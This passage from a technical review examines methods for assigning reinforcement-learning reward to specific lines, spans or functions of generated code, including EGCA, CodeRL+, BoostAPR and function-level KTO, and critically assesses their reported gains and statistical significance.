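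*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* instead trains a model to predict each prefix's chance of success from final results alone, without sampling completions. Each step's score is the change in that prediction when the step is added. The method improved detection of wrong steps on a reasoning benchmark, but the experiment wasn't specific to code.

Like plain GRPO, branching gives no signal if every program fails, because every prefix then has a value of 0.

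## Comparing a failing run with a reference run

If a correct program for the task exists, one can run it and the failing program on the same input and look for where the two runs first differ. Researchers have compared runs this way for decades to explain failures. *Understanding Differences among Executions with Variational Traces* (2018) describes three difficulties: matching steps between the two runs, storing all the recorded values, and handling programs that don't behave the same way every time.

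Matching is easiest if the correct program is almost a copy of the wrong one. *TraceDiff* (Suzuki, Soares and colleagues, 2017) describes a teaching tool that searches for a small edit that makes a student's program correct, then runs both versions and highlights the first step where their values differ. In a trial with 17 students, five of the nine who used the tool on one faulty program repaired it, and none of the eight who used an ordinary visual debugger did. Over all the tasks, however, the measured differences between the groups weren't statistically significant.

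Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment (EGCA), which Kumar and colleagues published in March 2026, uses the comparison to direct training. The reference run comes from the solution supplied with each problem in APPS+, the cleaned dataset from the StepCoder project. The policy is not given that solution, and its program may be quite different, so matching the two runs is harder than in TraceDiff.

### Four routes for a generated program

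EGCA starts by making the policy's programs resemble the reference. A helper language model reads the task and the reference solution and writes a list of constraints, such as which data structures a solution may use or what form its loops should take. The policy gets these constraints in its prompt and writes 16 programs per task. Each program then goes down the first of four routes whose condition it meets:

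| Route | Condition | Share of programs | Where the advantage goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | It doesn't parse, or it crashes | 8% | The reported location |
| Constraint | It breaks a constraint or fails a structural check | 12% | Every token |
| Correct | It passes every test | 45% | Every token |
| Logic | It runs and resembles the reference but fails a test | 35% | The code where the runs first differ |

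For the structural check, EGCA turns both programs into control-flow graphs, which show the order in which statements can run. It scores how similar the graphs are, and a program fails the check if its scores are below fixed thresholds.

The order of the routes matters for crashes. The `month_name` function from the section on error messages reads the year instead of the month on line 2 and crashes on line 3. A comparison with a correct version would reveal the mistake right after line 2, where `month` is 2026 in one run and 12 in the other. But EGCA's main definition sends crashes down the syntax route, so it would penalise line 3, as RLTF does. (An appendix to the paper lists only parsing and compiling failures under this route, which leaves the treatment of crashes unclear.)

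### Putting the whole advantage on one piece of code

For a program on the logic route, EGCA takes the first test input that the program fails and runs both programs on it. It divides each run into blocks, an average of 12.4 per program, and records the values of the variables after each one. If Sₖ is the state of the policy's program after block k and Rₖ is the state of the reference, the block to blame is

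k* = the smallest k for which Sₖ ≠ Rₖ

The advantage of each token is then

aₜ = A / (number of tokens in block k*) if token t is in that block, otherwise 0

Here A is the program's reward minus the group's average. On the constraint and correct routes, every token gets A divided by the number of tokens in the program. The tokens' advantages therefore add up to A on every route, and the routes differ only in how they divide A among the tokens.

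Suppose a failing program has twelve lines of ten tokens each and an advantage of −0.25. Spreading the advantage evenly gives each of the 120 tokens about −0.002. If EGCA identifies one line as faulty, that line's ten tokens get −0.025 each and the other 110 get zero.

The formula can reward faulty code, which Kumar and colleagues don't discuss. The reward is the share of tests passed, so a failing program can score above its group's average. Suppose four programs pass three, two, none and none of three tests. The average reward is 0.42, and the second program gets an advantage of +0.25 even though it is wrong. The logic route assigns all of that advantage to the block where the program's run went wrong, so training makes the faulty code more likely. Spreading the advantage evenly would also reward the faulty line, but only a twelfth as much in a program of twelve lines of equal length. The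 problem disappears if only programs that pass every test earn a reward, because a failing program then can't score above the average. Another solution is to let the sign of the advantage determine which code gets more of it, as Wang and colleagues do in their system for interactive web pages.

### The longest increasing subsequence

Kumar and colleagues' own example is a function that should return the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list, meaning the longest run of rising numbers one can get by leaving some numbers out. With different names for the function and its variables, the faulty version reads:

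```python
def longest_rising(values):
    if len(values) == 0:
        return 0
    size = len(values)
    best = [1] * size
    for i in range(1, size):
        for j in range(i):
            if values[i] >= values[j]:             # should be >
                best[i] = max(best[i], best[j] + 1)
    return max(best)
```

The entry `best[i]` holds the length of the longest such subsequence that ends at position i. For the list 1, 3, 3, 5 the answer should be 3, but the function returns 4 because it counts both threes. The two programs make six comparisons each:

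| Step | i | j | Numbers compared | `best[i]` afterwards, faulty | `best[i]` afterwards, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 and 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 and 3 | 4 | 3 |

The runs diverge at step 3, where the function compares the two 3s. EGCA assigns the whole penalty to the code containing the comparison operator.

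However, a mechanical search for the first differing value could easily miss that line. Right after the comparison at step 3, all the variables still have the same values in both runs. They differ only after the next line, which changes `best[2]` from 2 to 3 and is not faulty. Finding the fault requires working out that this assignment ran because the comparison came out differently. Kumar and colleagues use the helper model for this, by default Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, because they found that matching the programs' structure doesn't reliably connect a difference in the traces to the fault. The helper reads both traces and names the block, so the line label is its judgement, although the tests determine whether the program is correct.

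The first difference can also be harmless. The faulty median function from earlier begins with `m = z` and overwrites `m` where necessary. An equally good reference could begin with `m = x` and have the same branch structure. On the failing input 2, 1, 3, `m` would be 3 in the faulty run and 2 in the reference run after the first line. The formula would mark that line as faulty, although the fault is in line 6. A good helper might treat this as a harmless difference in starting values, but it would then not be following the formula.

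### Correct programs that don't resemble the reference

The constraints can cause a correct program to be treated as a failure, because EGCA multiplies the reward by 0 if a program breaks a constraint, even if it passes every test. For example, a program that uses binary search can find the longest increasing subsequence faster than one that compares every pair of numbers. If the helper had written a constraint that requires two nested loops, the faster program would have received a reward of 0 and probably a negative advantage.

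Failing only the structural check is less serious because the program keeps its test reward. EGCA spreads credit evenly over the program, and if the program passes every test, this is the same treatment it would get on the correct route. If it fails a test, EGCA doesn't look for the faulty line. Kumar and colleagues write that correct programs rarely fail the check in their setting, but they give no count. They suggest exempting programs that pass every test from the constraints, which would remove the false failures.

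Experience with student programs suggests that a strict check would exclude many programs. CLARA, the repair tool in *Automated Clustering and Program Repair for Introductory Programming Assignments* (2016), matches two programs only if they have the same loop structure and their variables can be paired so that each pair takes the same values in the same order. It allows different arrangements of `if` statements and can draw on many correct student solutions instead of one. Even so, according to *Flexible Control Flow Graph Alignment for Delivering Data-Driven Feedback* (2024), CLARA's repair process failed on 35.5% of the incorrect programs in one evaluation on introductory assignments. EGCA probably excludes fewer programs, because it needs only a similarity score above a threshold and its constraints push the policy towards the reference's structure.

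*Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) uses neither the structural check nor the traces. It shows the policy one of the policy's own passing programs for the task and measures how much this changes the probability the policy gives to each token of another attempt. Tokens with a large change get more of the GRPO advantage. In one example, the two programs used different algorithms to count the edges that must be removed from a graph to leave no cycles. The tokens that determined the algorithm got most of the weight, while indentation, brackets and ordinary loops got almost none. The weights reflect where the policy would write something different after seeing the passing program, which is not necessarily where the attempt is wrong.

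### CodeRL+ and the values of variables

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CodeRL+*, also use recorded runs, but they don't label lines or need a reference solution. They take programs by the policy that ran without crashing and failed a test, and ask the policy to predict the final value of each variable for a given input. The reward is the share it gets right:

reward = variables predicted correctly / variables asked about

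These exercises make up 40% of each training batch, and the rest is ordinary code writing with a reward of 1 or 0 from the tests. The idea is that a policy will write faulty loops if it can't follow what a loop does. Ordinary training on test results improved the policy's ability to predict all the values in a run by only about 4%.

The exercises can omit the value that is wrong. Jiang and colleagues ask only about simple values such as numbers and text, which excludes lists. In the subsequence function, this leaves only `size`, `i` and `j`, which end at 4, 3 and 2 in both the faulty program and the correct one. The policy can therefore earn the full reward without identifying the wrong value in `best`, though it still has to trace the loops.

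With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct as the policy, CodeRL+ solved 90.9% of HumanEval, up from 88.4% before training. GRPO solved 87.2%, or six fewer problems than CodeRL+. On MBPP, CodeRL+ scored 76.2% and GRPO 72.1%. The gap was much larger in predicting what a given function returns, where CodeRL+ reached 85.0% accuracy and GRPO 66.0%. Results got worse when Jiang and colleagues used passing programs as well as failing ones, prepared the exercises before training, or asked only about inputs and outputs instead of all the variables. This last result suggests that the values inside a run carry information that the final output doesn't.

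### Results, and how much chance could explain

Kumar and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, with 6.7 billion parameters, on APPS+ and compared EGCA with other methods:

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 65.4% |
| PPO | 78.0% | 65.6% |
| GRPO | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| RLTF (penalises the line in the error message) | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| StepCoder's mask (ignores lines no test ran) | 78.7% | 67.0% |
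| CodeRL+ | 81.6% | 67.4% |
| EGCA | 82.1% | 68.9% |

EGCA has the best score on both benchmarks, and its training took 18% longer than GRPO's. That is a small overhead compared with that of the prefix search in the previous section, which can require 100 extra completions for one program.

The differences are small, though. On HumanEval's 164 problems, the 3.1-point lead over GRPO is about five problems, and the lead over CodeRL+ is less than one problem. The StepCoder scores exactly match those Dou and colleagues published in 2024 for their full method, which includes the curriculum, so that row may not come from a new run with the mask alone.

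Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a rule of thumb for judging such a lead. If two models answer each of N questions once, and one of them has accuracy p, the standard error of the difference between them is about

√( p × (1 − p) / N )

The standard error for an accuracy of 79% on 164 problems is 3.2 points, so EGCA's lead of 3.1 points on HumanEval is about one standard error. A lead usually counts as significant at about two standard errors. If Kumar and colleagues tested on all 974 MBPP problems, the lead of 1.5 points there is also about one standard error. The scores for GRPO and EGCA don't correspond to whole numbers of HumanEval problems, so they are probably averages over several attempts at each problem, which reduces the noise. Wang estimates that with enough attempts, a difference of two to four points on HumanEval can be significant, so EGCA's lead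 there is borderline.

That calculation covers only the noise in testing a finished model. Training the same model again with a different random seed also changes the score, and Kumar and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor error bars. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between repeated runs of reinforcement learning. With that much variation, one would need 44 runs of each method to establish a gain of 3 points. If EGCA's runs had a standard deviation of only 1 point, about two runs of each method would be enough, but nobody has measured how much they vary.

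### Does the location of the penalty matter?

None of the training experiments in the earlier sections on RLTF, PRLCoder and prefix completion put the same penalty on a random line for comparison. Kumar and colleagues did:

| Where the advantage goes on the logic route | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| First block where the runs differ | 82.1% | 68.9% |
| Last block where they differ | 80.2% | 67.5% |
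| Random block that ran | 79.6% | 67.1% |
| Whole program | 79.0% | 67.4% |

The scores in the last row are identical to those of plain GRPO, so the two are probably the same run. GRPO didn't have the constraints in its prompts, so this row differs from the first in more than where the penalty is applied. The random block is the better comparison if that run kept the rest of EGCA. Choosing the first difference instead of a random block added 2.5 points on HumanEval, or about four problems, and 1.8 points on MBPP. This is the most direct evidence so far that putting the penalty on the right line helps, but it comes from one run per setting and has the same margin of error as the main results. Kumar and colleagues also say that results get steadily worse as more of the advantage spreads to the rest of the program, but they give no figures.

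They also don't report how often the blamed block contains the fault. *My FAULT* (2026) includes such a check for a different method, which penalises AI agents' steps based on a diagnosis of what went wrong. The step with the largest penalty matched the one a judge considered decisive in only 82 of 300 failed attempts (27%), though this was still much better than a random ranking. EGCA may do better or worse, since it has a reference run to compare against, but people could easily check a few hundred of its labels by hand.

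### Could the policy be learning from the helper?

The helper model is itself a capable programmer, so EGCA's gains might come from its knowledge instead of from better-placed penalties. It never gives the policy any code, but its constraints describe how a correct solution is built. Kumar and colleagues tried helpers of different strengths:

| Helper | Helper's own score (HumanEval, MBPP) | Policy trained with it (HumanEval, MBPP) |
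|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | | 79.0%, 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7%, 69.2% | 78.9%, 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 84.8%, 79.2% | 82.1%, 68.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not given | 83.7%, 67.8% |

They emphasise that the policy trained with the smallest helper beat that helper by 8.2 points on HumanEval, and conclude that it can't have been copying. But the policy scored 78.6% before training and gained only 0.3 points. With this helper, EGCA did slightly worse than GRPO on both benchmarks, and on MBPP the policy scored below the helper. EGCA beat GRPO only with the two larger helpers, and the 7-billion-parameter one outscored the policy on both benchmarks. A model that programs better is probably also better at reading traces, so these results are compatible with either copying or better trace reading.

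The strongest helper raised the HumanEval score by 1.6 points but lowered the MBPP score by 1.1. Kumar and colleagues mention only the HumanEval change in their discussion and interpret it as diminishing returns. Changes of this size in opposite directions could also be due to chance.

In two further controls, the policy learned from the helper directly. Imitating programs written by the helper lowered its scores to 60.9% and 58.1%, and using the helper's critique as the reward gave 76.3% and 66.1%. The imitation result is weak evidence about copying, because imitation does badly on this dataset whoever wrote the programs. Training on APPS+'s own solutions lowered the scores to 71.9% and 60.3% in the same comparison, and to 55.5% and 54.8% in Dou and colleagues' experiments. The critique result is more informative, because the helper judged whole programs and the policy still scored below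 GRPO. Giving GRPO the same constraints in its prompts, without the traces, would be a more conclusive control.

### What added tests change

A new test can move a wrong program from the correct route to the logic route. The subsequence function's description gives the example 10, 9, 2, 5, 3, 7, 101, 18. This list has no repeated numbers, so `>=` and `>` always give the same result on it, and the faulty function passes even though the test runs every line except the one for empty lists. With only that test, EGCA would spread a reward over the whole program, including the wrong comparison. Adding a test with the list 1, 3, 3, 5 exposes the fault and gives EGCA a failing run to trace.

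Even when a program already fails a test, adding more tests can change which line EGCA labels as faulty, because it traces only the first failing input. Suppose the `price` function from earlier gives the discount for more than ten items instead of ten or more, and multiplies by 0.09 instead of 0.9. With ten items, the run skips the discount, so it departs from the reference at the comparison. With twelve, it departs at the multiplication. Both labels are right, but each training update penalises only one of the two lines, depending on which test runs first.

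Tests that the program passes raise its reward but don't affect which line gets the blame, as they would in a suspiciousness formula. The faulty subsequence function passes one of the two tests in the suite above, and would pass nine of ten if someone added eight more lists without repeats. If the other programs in its group fail most of these tests, its advantage becomes positive, and all of that advantage goes to the incorrect comparison.

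If a test's expected output is wrong, correct programs fail it and go down the logic route. If such a program is built like the reference, the two runs never differ, and the formula has no block to choose. A system could use this as a warning that the test is wrong and drop the penalty. Kumar and colleagues don't describe what EGCA does in this case, and a helper that has to name a block may label a correct one faulty. If the reference contains the same mistake as the test, there is no such warning. A correct program then differs from the reference at the line where it gets the task right, and that line gets the whole penalty.

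## Dividing a patch's reward among its edited lines

A policy that repairs an existing project writes a patch, which often changes several places. One change may fix the bug while another only rewords a message. In *BOOSTAPR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to divide a patch's reward among its changes. The model needs no reference solution and learns from stack traces, which list the functions that were active when a program failed.

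The policy is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Its training tasks come from SWE-Gym, where about half the tasks have tests that can reject a correct patch. The policy is first trained to imitate patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that passed every test. It then writes four patches per task, and the results of running them are used to train two reward models with 7 billion parameters each.

### Two reward models and one total

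The first model scores the whole patch. Its training target is higher when the patch applies cleanly to the code and when it passes more tests, and lower when the patch is longer. The model reads only the patch. When Li and colleagues also gave it the bug report and code, the policy's final score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 40.7% to 38.9%. They suspect the model had learned to recognise easy tasks instead of good patches.

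The second model scores spans. A span is an unbroken run of added or deleted lines, so it may be one line or twenty. A softmax turns the scores into shares of the reward:

share of span i = exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ / τ)

Here sᵢ is the score of span i, and the sum runs over all spans in the patch. The temperature τ sets how strongly the best span dominates, and Li and colleagues use 0.5. Each token then gets

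reward at token t = S × aₜ

where S is the score of the whole patch and aₜ is the share of the token's span divided by the number of tokens in that span. Tokens outside the spans, such as file names and unchanged lines, get 0. The last token also gets a penalty if the output isn't a valid patch.

Suppose a patch for the `price` function from earlier corrects the comparison, adds an input check that no test needs, and rewords a log message. If the whole patch scores 0.8, the reward might divide like this:

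| Edit | Span score | Share | Tokens | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the comparison | 1.0 | 67% | 10 | 0.053 |
| Adds an input check | 0.5 | 24% | 30 | 0.007 |
| Rewords the log message | 0 | 9% | 10 | 0.007 |

The shares always add up to 1, so the total reward stays at 0.8 however the line model divides it. The policy therefore can't earn more by writing lines that are easy to get right, a problem Dai and colleagues had to fix. An extra harmless edit only takes reward away from the other edits.

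If a patch has a single span, that span's share of the reward is 1 whatever its score, so the line model gives the policy no information about which edit mattered. The line model added nothing on QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs with single-line bugs, but the policy already solved 95% of them, so there was little room for improvement.

As in PRLCoder, PPO spreads a span's reward to the tokens before it. With Li and colleagues' settings, this effect halves about every 11 tokens, not counting any correction by the value model. The file name just above a well-scored edit therefore gets some of the credit.

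### Labels from stack traces

To train the line model, Li and colleagues label the spans of the policy's patches by four rules. The percentages are shares of the 9,248 labels on failing patches:

| Result of the patch | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It passes every test | All spans positive | |
| It fails an identifiable assertion | Spans on the stack trace negative, others neutral | 62% |
| It fails with a trace but no clear assertion | Edited functions on the trace get lower scores | 27% |
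| It doesn't apply to the code | The same label for every span | 11% |

The model then learns from pairs of one positive and one negative span, with the loss

loss = −log σ(s₊ − s₋)

which falls as the positive span's score rises above the negative one's. All the positive spans come from passing patches and all the negative ones from failing patches, so no pair compares two spans of the same patch. The model could therefore do well in training by recognising good patches, without learning which edit in a patch matters. Yet the softmax uses its scores only to compare spans within one patch.

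Like error messages, stack traces are less useful for wrong answers than for crashes. A test that checks whether `price(10, 5)` equals 45 fails after `price` has returned, so the trace lists the test but not `price`. Li and colleagues don't explain how they label such failures, and the trace in their worked example includes an edited function.

RLTF penalises the line in an error message, whereas BoostAPR uses the whole chain of calls, which is more likely to include the faulty code. The chain is still a rough guide. In *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs*, only 49 of 135 real bugs caused a crash, and ranking code by its position in the trace put a faulty statement in the top ten for 37% of the crashing bugs and 13% of all bugs. BoostAPR's task is easier because it chooses only among the edited spans, and a model's patches may crash more often than released software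 does.

A failing patch may also contain no wrong edits. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the policy found the main fault in the plotting library Matplotlib but left out a change needed in a second file. If a stack trace ran through the first edit, that edit would get a negative label, even though the mistake was leaving out the second.

### Irrelevant edits in passing patches

If the three-part patch for `price` passes, all three edits get positive labels, including the reworded message. Edits that never run, such as changes to documentation, can't appear on a stack trace, so they are labeled neutral when a patch fails, unless the patch doesn't apply. As a result, nearly all the evidence the line model gets about these edits is positive.

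In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) measured how common unneeded edits are by removing one block of changes at a time from a patch and rerunning the tests. They used 6,728 patches that were written by 18 recent models and had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. On average, 11% of a patch's code blocks were unnecessary for passing. This average weights every patch equally, regardless of its number of blocks. In a set of 14,591 blocks, 3,753 (26%) could each be removed without making the tests fail, and this figure is more relevant to a method that labels each block.

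Some of these blocks are useful. The same procedure marks 33% of the blocks in developers' own patches as unnecessary, because the tests don't check everything the developers intended. BoostAPR also penalises long patches, so its policy may write fewer unneeded edits. Without such a penalty, a model can add a lot of extra code. In one case from *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), a one-line change would have fixed the bug, but GPT-5.4 added 60 lines that no test required.

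Removing edited spans one at a time could also give better labels. A passing patch with three spans needs only three more test runs, and a span could be labeled neutral instead of positive if the tests still pass without it. But if two spans do the same job, both would be labeled neutral, since the tests pass when either one is removed. This method also helps little with failing patches, which usually still fail after a span is removed.

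*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) replaces an edit instead of removing it. The method returns the agent to the point where it made the edit, samples an alternative, and lets the agent continue from there. In one example, the original edit had a typo in an error message and the attempt failed, while an attempt with the alternative passed. The original edit therefore got an advantage of 0 − 1 = −1. The method also works on failed attempts, but each comparison requires another attempt, and a single alternative gives a noisy estimate.

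If a patch that passed the original tests fails an added one, BoostAPR removes the positive labels from the patch's spans and gives negative labels to any spans on the new stack trace. Added tests that the patch passes don't change its labels. Agents can write some of the useful tests. In Goel and colleagues' study, tests that agents had added to their patches caught 102 of about 450 artificial faults that the benchmark's tests missed.

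### How much the line model adds

Most of BoostAPR's improvement on SWE-bench Verified came from the whole-patch score:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J | HumanEval-Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 11.3% | 64.0% |
| Imitation only | 23.4% | 14.9% | 73.1% |
| With whole-patch score | 38.3% | 19.2% | 79.4% |
| With line model as well | 40.7% | 24.8% | 84.5% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the whole-patch score added 14.9 points, and the line model added 2.4, or about 12 of 500 tasks. On Defects4J, the line model added 5.6 points, more than the whole-patch score's 4.3. The Defects4J bugs are in Java and the policy trained only on Python, so Li and colleagues think line rewards help most on unfamiliar kinds of code. All these policies are weak by current standards; the models in Goel and colleagues' study solved 64% to 89% of SWE-bench Verified.

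Unlike most of the experiments described so far, this one was repeated, with three training runs. The standard deviation across runs was 0.3 points without the line model and 0.5 with it. In one run, the system with the line model solved 30 new tasks but failed 18 that had been solved without it. Li and colleagues report a p-value of 0.049, but the usual two-sided test on those counts gives about 0.08, or 0.11 in its exact form. The gain is more convincing because it recurred in other settings. The line model added 2.3 points when GRPO replaced PPO, and 2.2 and 2.7 points with two smaller policies.

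### What cleaner labels are worth

Li and colleagues checked 150 labels by hand, 50 from each of the three rules for failing patches. Their judgements agreed with 82% of the labels from direct stack traces, 64% of those from the function-level rule, and 94% of those for patches that didn't apply, which leave little room for error. Weighting these figures by how often each rule was used gives an overall agreement of about 78%. The check didn't cover passing patches, so we can't tell from it how many irrelevant edits had positive labels.

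If label quality matters, the line model should help more where the labels are better. Li and colleagues divided the SWE-bench Verified tasks by whether similar training examples had strong stack traces:

| Similar training examples | Tasks | Without line model | With line model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong stack traces | 312 | 39.7% | 43.3% | 3.6 points |
| Weaker rules only | 188 | 35.6% | 36.7% | 1.1 points |

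The 2.5-point difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily be due to chance. Its standard error in a single run would be nearly 3 points if tasks in both groups switched between solved and unsolved as often as in the run with 30 gains and 18 losses. The groups may also differ in other ways, since the tasks with strong traces were already easier without the line model.

In a more direct test, Li and colleagues gave 80 careful, hand-made labels five times the normal weight. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40.7% to 42.1%, or by seven tasks. That is more than half of what the line model had added with thousands of noisy labels, and the 80 labels took a few days' work at most. However, they report no repeated runs for this test and no run that gave extra weight to 80 ordinary labels. The result suggests that cleaner labels are worth the effort, but it doesn't show how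 much improvement to expect from them.

### Which unit should get the reward?

Li and colleagues also compared ways of dividing up a patch. A hunk is a group of nearby changes that a patch file lists together, along with some of the unchanged lines around them.

| Unit | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| Every token equally | 37.6% | 17.8% |
| Hunk | 39.1% | 21.3% |
| Statement | 40.3% | 22.1% |
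| Span of edited lines | 40.7% | 24.8% |

On SWE-bench Verified, spans beat statements by only two tasks. The gap is larger on Defects4J, where Li and colleagues point to parsing as a cause. Finding statements requires a parser for each programming language, and the method has to fall back on something simpler when parsing fails. Any text-processing tool can find spans of edited lines. No run scored each line separately, so the comparison doesn't strictly test line labels.

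The temperature test comes closer to showing whether the line model's ranking matters. At τ = 2, the three edits in the `price` example would get 42%, 33% and 25% of the reward, close to equal shares. The policy trained at this temperature scored 38.6%, barely above the 38.3% without the line model. At τ = 0.5 it scored 40.7%, and at τ = 0.25, where the best edit in the example would get 87%, it scored 39.4%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from favouring some spans over others rather than from moving the reward onto edited lines. A run with randomly chosen shares would have tested this better.

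### The variance argument

An appendix to the paper argues that concentrating the reward on a few tokens makes training less noisy. With one reward R for a patch of T tokens, the estimated policy gradient is

R × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

where gₜ is the change in the weights that makes token t more likely. Every token adds some random variation, so the variance grows in proportion to T. If only k tokens get any reward, the variance grows in proportion to k instead. For a patch of 100 tokens with 20 in edited lines, Li and colleagues conclude that a perfect allocation would cut the variance to a fifth.

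This assumes that the tokens' contributions are roughly independent and that the other 80 tokens don't affect the result. In a patch, those other tokens do affect it, because the file name determines which file changes and the unchanged lines have to match the existing code or the patch won't apply. A gradient that ignored these tokens would be less noisy, but the policy wouldn't learn from it where to make an edit. BoostAPR's actual training avoids this problem because PPO passes some credit back to earlier tokens, which also brings back some of the noise. The proof also compares upper bounds on the variance, so it doesn't establish how much the variance itself falls.

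The appendix also derives that the best way to divide the reward is in proportion to how much replacing each token would change the result, for better or worse. By this rule, the largest share in a failing patch should go to the harmful edit, but BoostAPR's line model gives it to the edit that looks most helpful. This still makes sense if the patch's score is positive, because the harmful edit gets less reward than the others. If the score is negative, as it can be for a long patch that doesn't apply, the edit that looks most helpful gets the largest penalty.

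The line model raised the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio from 1.42 to 1.83. If this ratio is the mean divided by the standard deviation, the increase is equivalent to reducing the variance by a factor of about 1.7 for the same signal, compared with a factor of 5 in the idealised example. Training with the line model reached 38.3% in about 200 steps instead of 300.

### Giving each function its own tests

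Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, use a larger unit, the function, so that they can test it directly. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites a reference solution as several functions. The rewrite has to pass the original tests.
2. The same model suggests test inputs for each function, and running the reference supplies the expected outputs.
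3. The policy gets the functions with empty bodies and fills them in, eight times per task.
4. Each function the policy wrote replaces its counterpart in the reference program, and the function's own tests run.

This isolates functions as PRLCoder isolates lines, so there is no need to infer blame from a stack trace. The faults are the policy's own mistakes, whereas PRLCoder introduces faults deliberately. However, correct lines in a wrong function also get the function's negative label, and the policy has to divide its program into the same functions as the reference.

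The labels go into Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which trains on single outputs marked good or bad and needs no reward model. The total loss is the loss for the whole program plus the average loss for its functions, where each loss is

1 − σ(β × (r − z)) for correct code, and 1 − σ(β × (z − r)) for wrong code

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio of the code's current probability to its probability when training began, z is a reference point for how far the policy has moved overall, and β sets the sensitivity. The loss falls when correct functions become more likely and wrong ones less likely, even when both are in the same program.

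Function labels made little difference on easy benchmarks but helped on two hard ones:

| Policy | BigCodeBench Hard, program labels only | With function labels | LiveCodeBench, program labels only | With function labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | 6.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 11.5% | 12.8% | 11.6% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion | 12.2% | 12.8% | 12.7% | 13.1% |

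BigCodeBench Hard has 148 tasks, so the largest gain on it equals two tasks. With the 3-billion-parameter policy, however, function labels gave higher scores on both benchmarks in each of three training runs, by about 1.5 points on average.

The evidence that the labels find the fault is stronger. Nechnech and colleagues took failing programs that had some functions labelled correct and others labelled wrong, and replaced some functions with the reference versions. Replacing the functions labelled wrong repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions labelled correct repaired 1.2%. BoostAPR's labels have had no comparable test.

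Function tests can also expose faults in programs that pass the original suite, where BoostAPR would label every edit positive. In one program that should return the smallest number of time slots needed to schedule a set of tasks, a function ignored the total number of tasks. The original tests missed this fault, but the function's own tests caught it. When Nechnech and colleagues left out the labels that conflicted with the whole program's result, the 3-billion-parameter policy's score on BigCodeBench Hard fell to 11.5%, the same as without function labels.

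The tests for a single function can be weak too. In a task about matching pairs of shoes, the only usable test for one function had an empty list as input, so a wrong function got a positive label. Adding a test with a non-empty list of shoes could correct the label. The generated tests caught 92.6% of about 28,000 mutants, which are copies of the reference functions with small artificial changes, but these changes may be easier to catch than a policy's own mistakes.

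This method would be hard to apply to the repository repairs that BoostAPR trains on. Even for short problems, only 44% of the rewritten solutions from one of the two training collections passed their original tests. A correct patch may also differ so much from the developers' repair that there is no matching reference function to put the policy's code into. In Li and colleagues' analysis, 41% of the correct patches for SWE-bench shared less than half their tokens with the developers' repair.

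## Line labels from models that read the code

Current language models can often name a faulty line after reading only the program and the task description. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on short programs.

### Seeded faults in short programs

They started from 144 correct Python solutions to problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and made 610 faulty versions. Each version has one changed expression, such as a number that is off by one, a wrong operator or a wrong variable, and fails at least one test. One of them, with its name and layout simplified, should return the largest profit from buying a share on one day and selling it on a later one:

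```python
def max_profit(prices):
    ans, mi = 0, inf               # line 1
    for v in prices:               # line 2
        ans = max(ans, v + mi)     # line 3, should be v - mi
        mi = min(mi, v)            # line 4
    return ans                     # line 5
```

The lowest price so far, `mi`, starts at infinity, so the function returns infinity for any list of prices. Every test runs all five lines and fails, so a suspiciousness formula would give the lines equal scores. But anyone who knows that profit is the selling price minus the buying price can see that line 3 is wrong.

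Daxerer and colleagues gave the description and the numbered program to three models: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8. The models never received the tests. Since they might have recognised familiar solutions, the researchers also rewrote each program in five ways that kept its behaviour, for example by renaming variables, adding useless code or restructuring loops. The table shows how often each model named the faulty statement:

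| Model | Original programs, reading only | Rewritten programs, reading only | Rewritten programs, told to run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.2% | 96.7% | 98.8% |

Older models did much worse on rewritten code. Daxerer and colleagues cite an experiment by Haroon and colleagues in which similar rewriting made models miss 78% of the faults they had found in the original programs. The comparable figure for GPT-6 Luna was about 4% on the two hardest kinds of rewriting. Better models probably explain only part of the difference, since the programs in the earlier experiment averaged 250 lines.

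Renaming variables had almost no effect. GPT-6 Luna and Qwen 3.8 lost the most accuracy when the rewriting restructured loops and wrapped conditions in double negatives, such as `not (not x < y)`. In about 70% of the new errors in those programs, the models blamed a doubly negated condition, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. The conditions were correct but looked odd, and the models had been told that the program contained a mistake.

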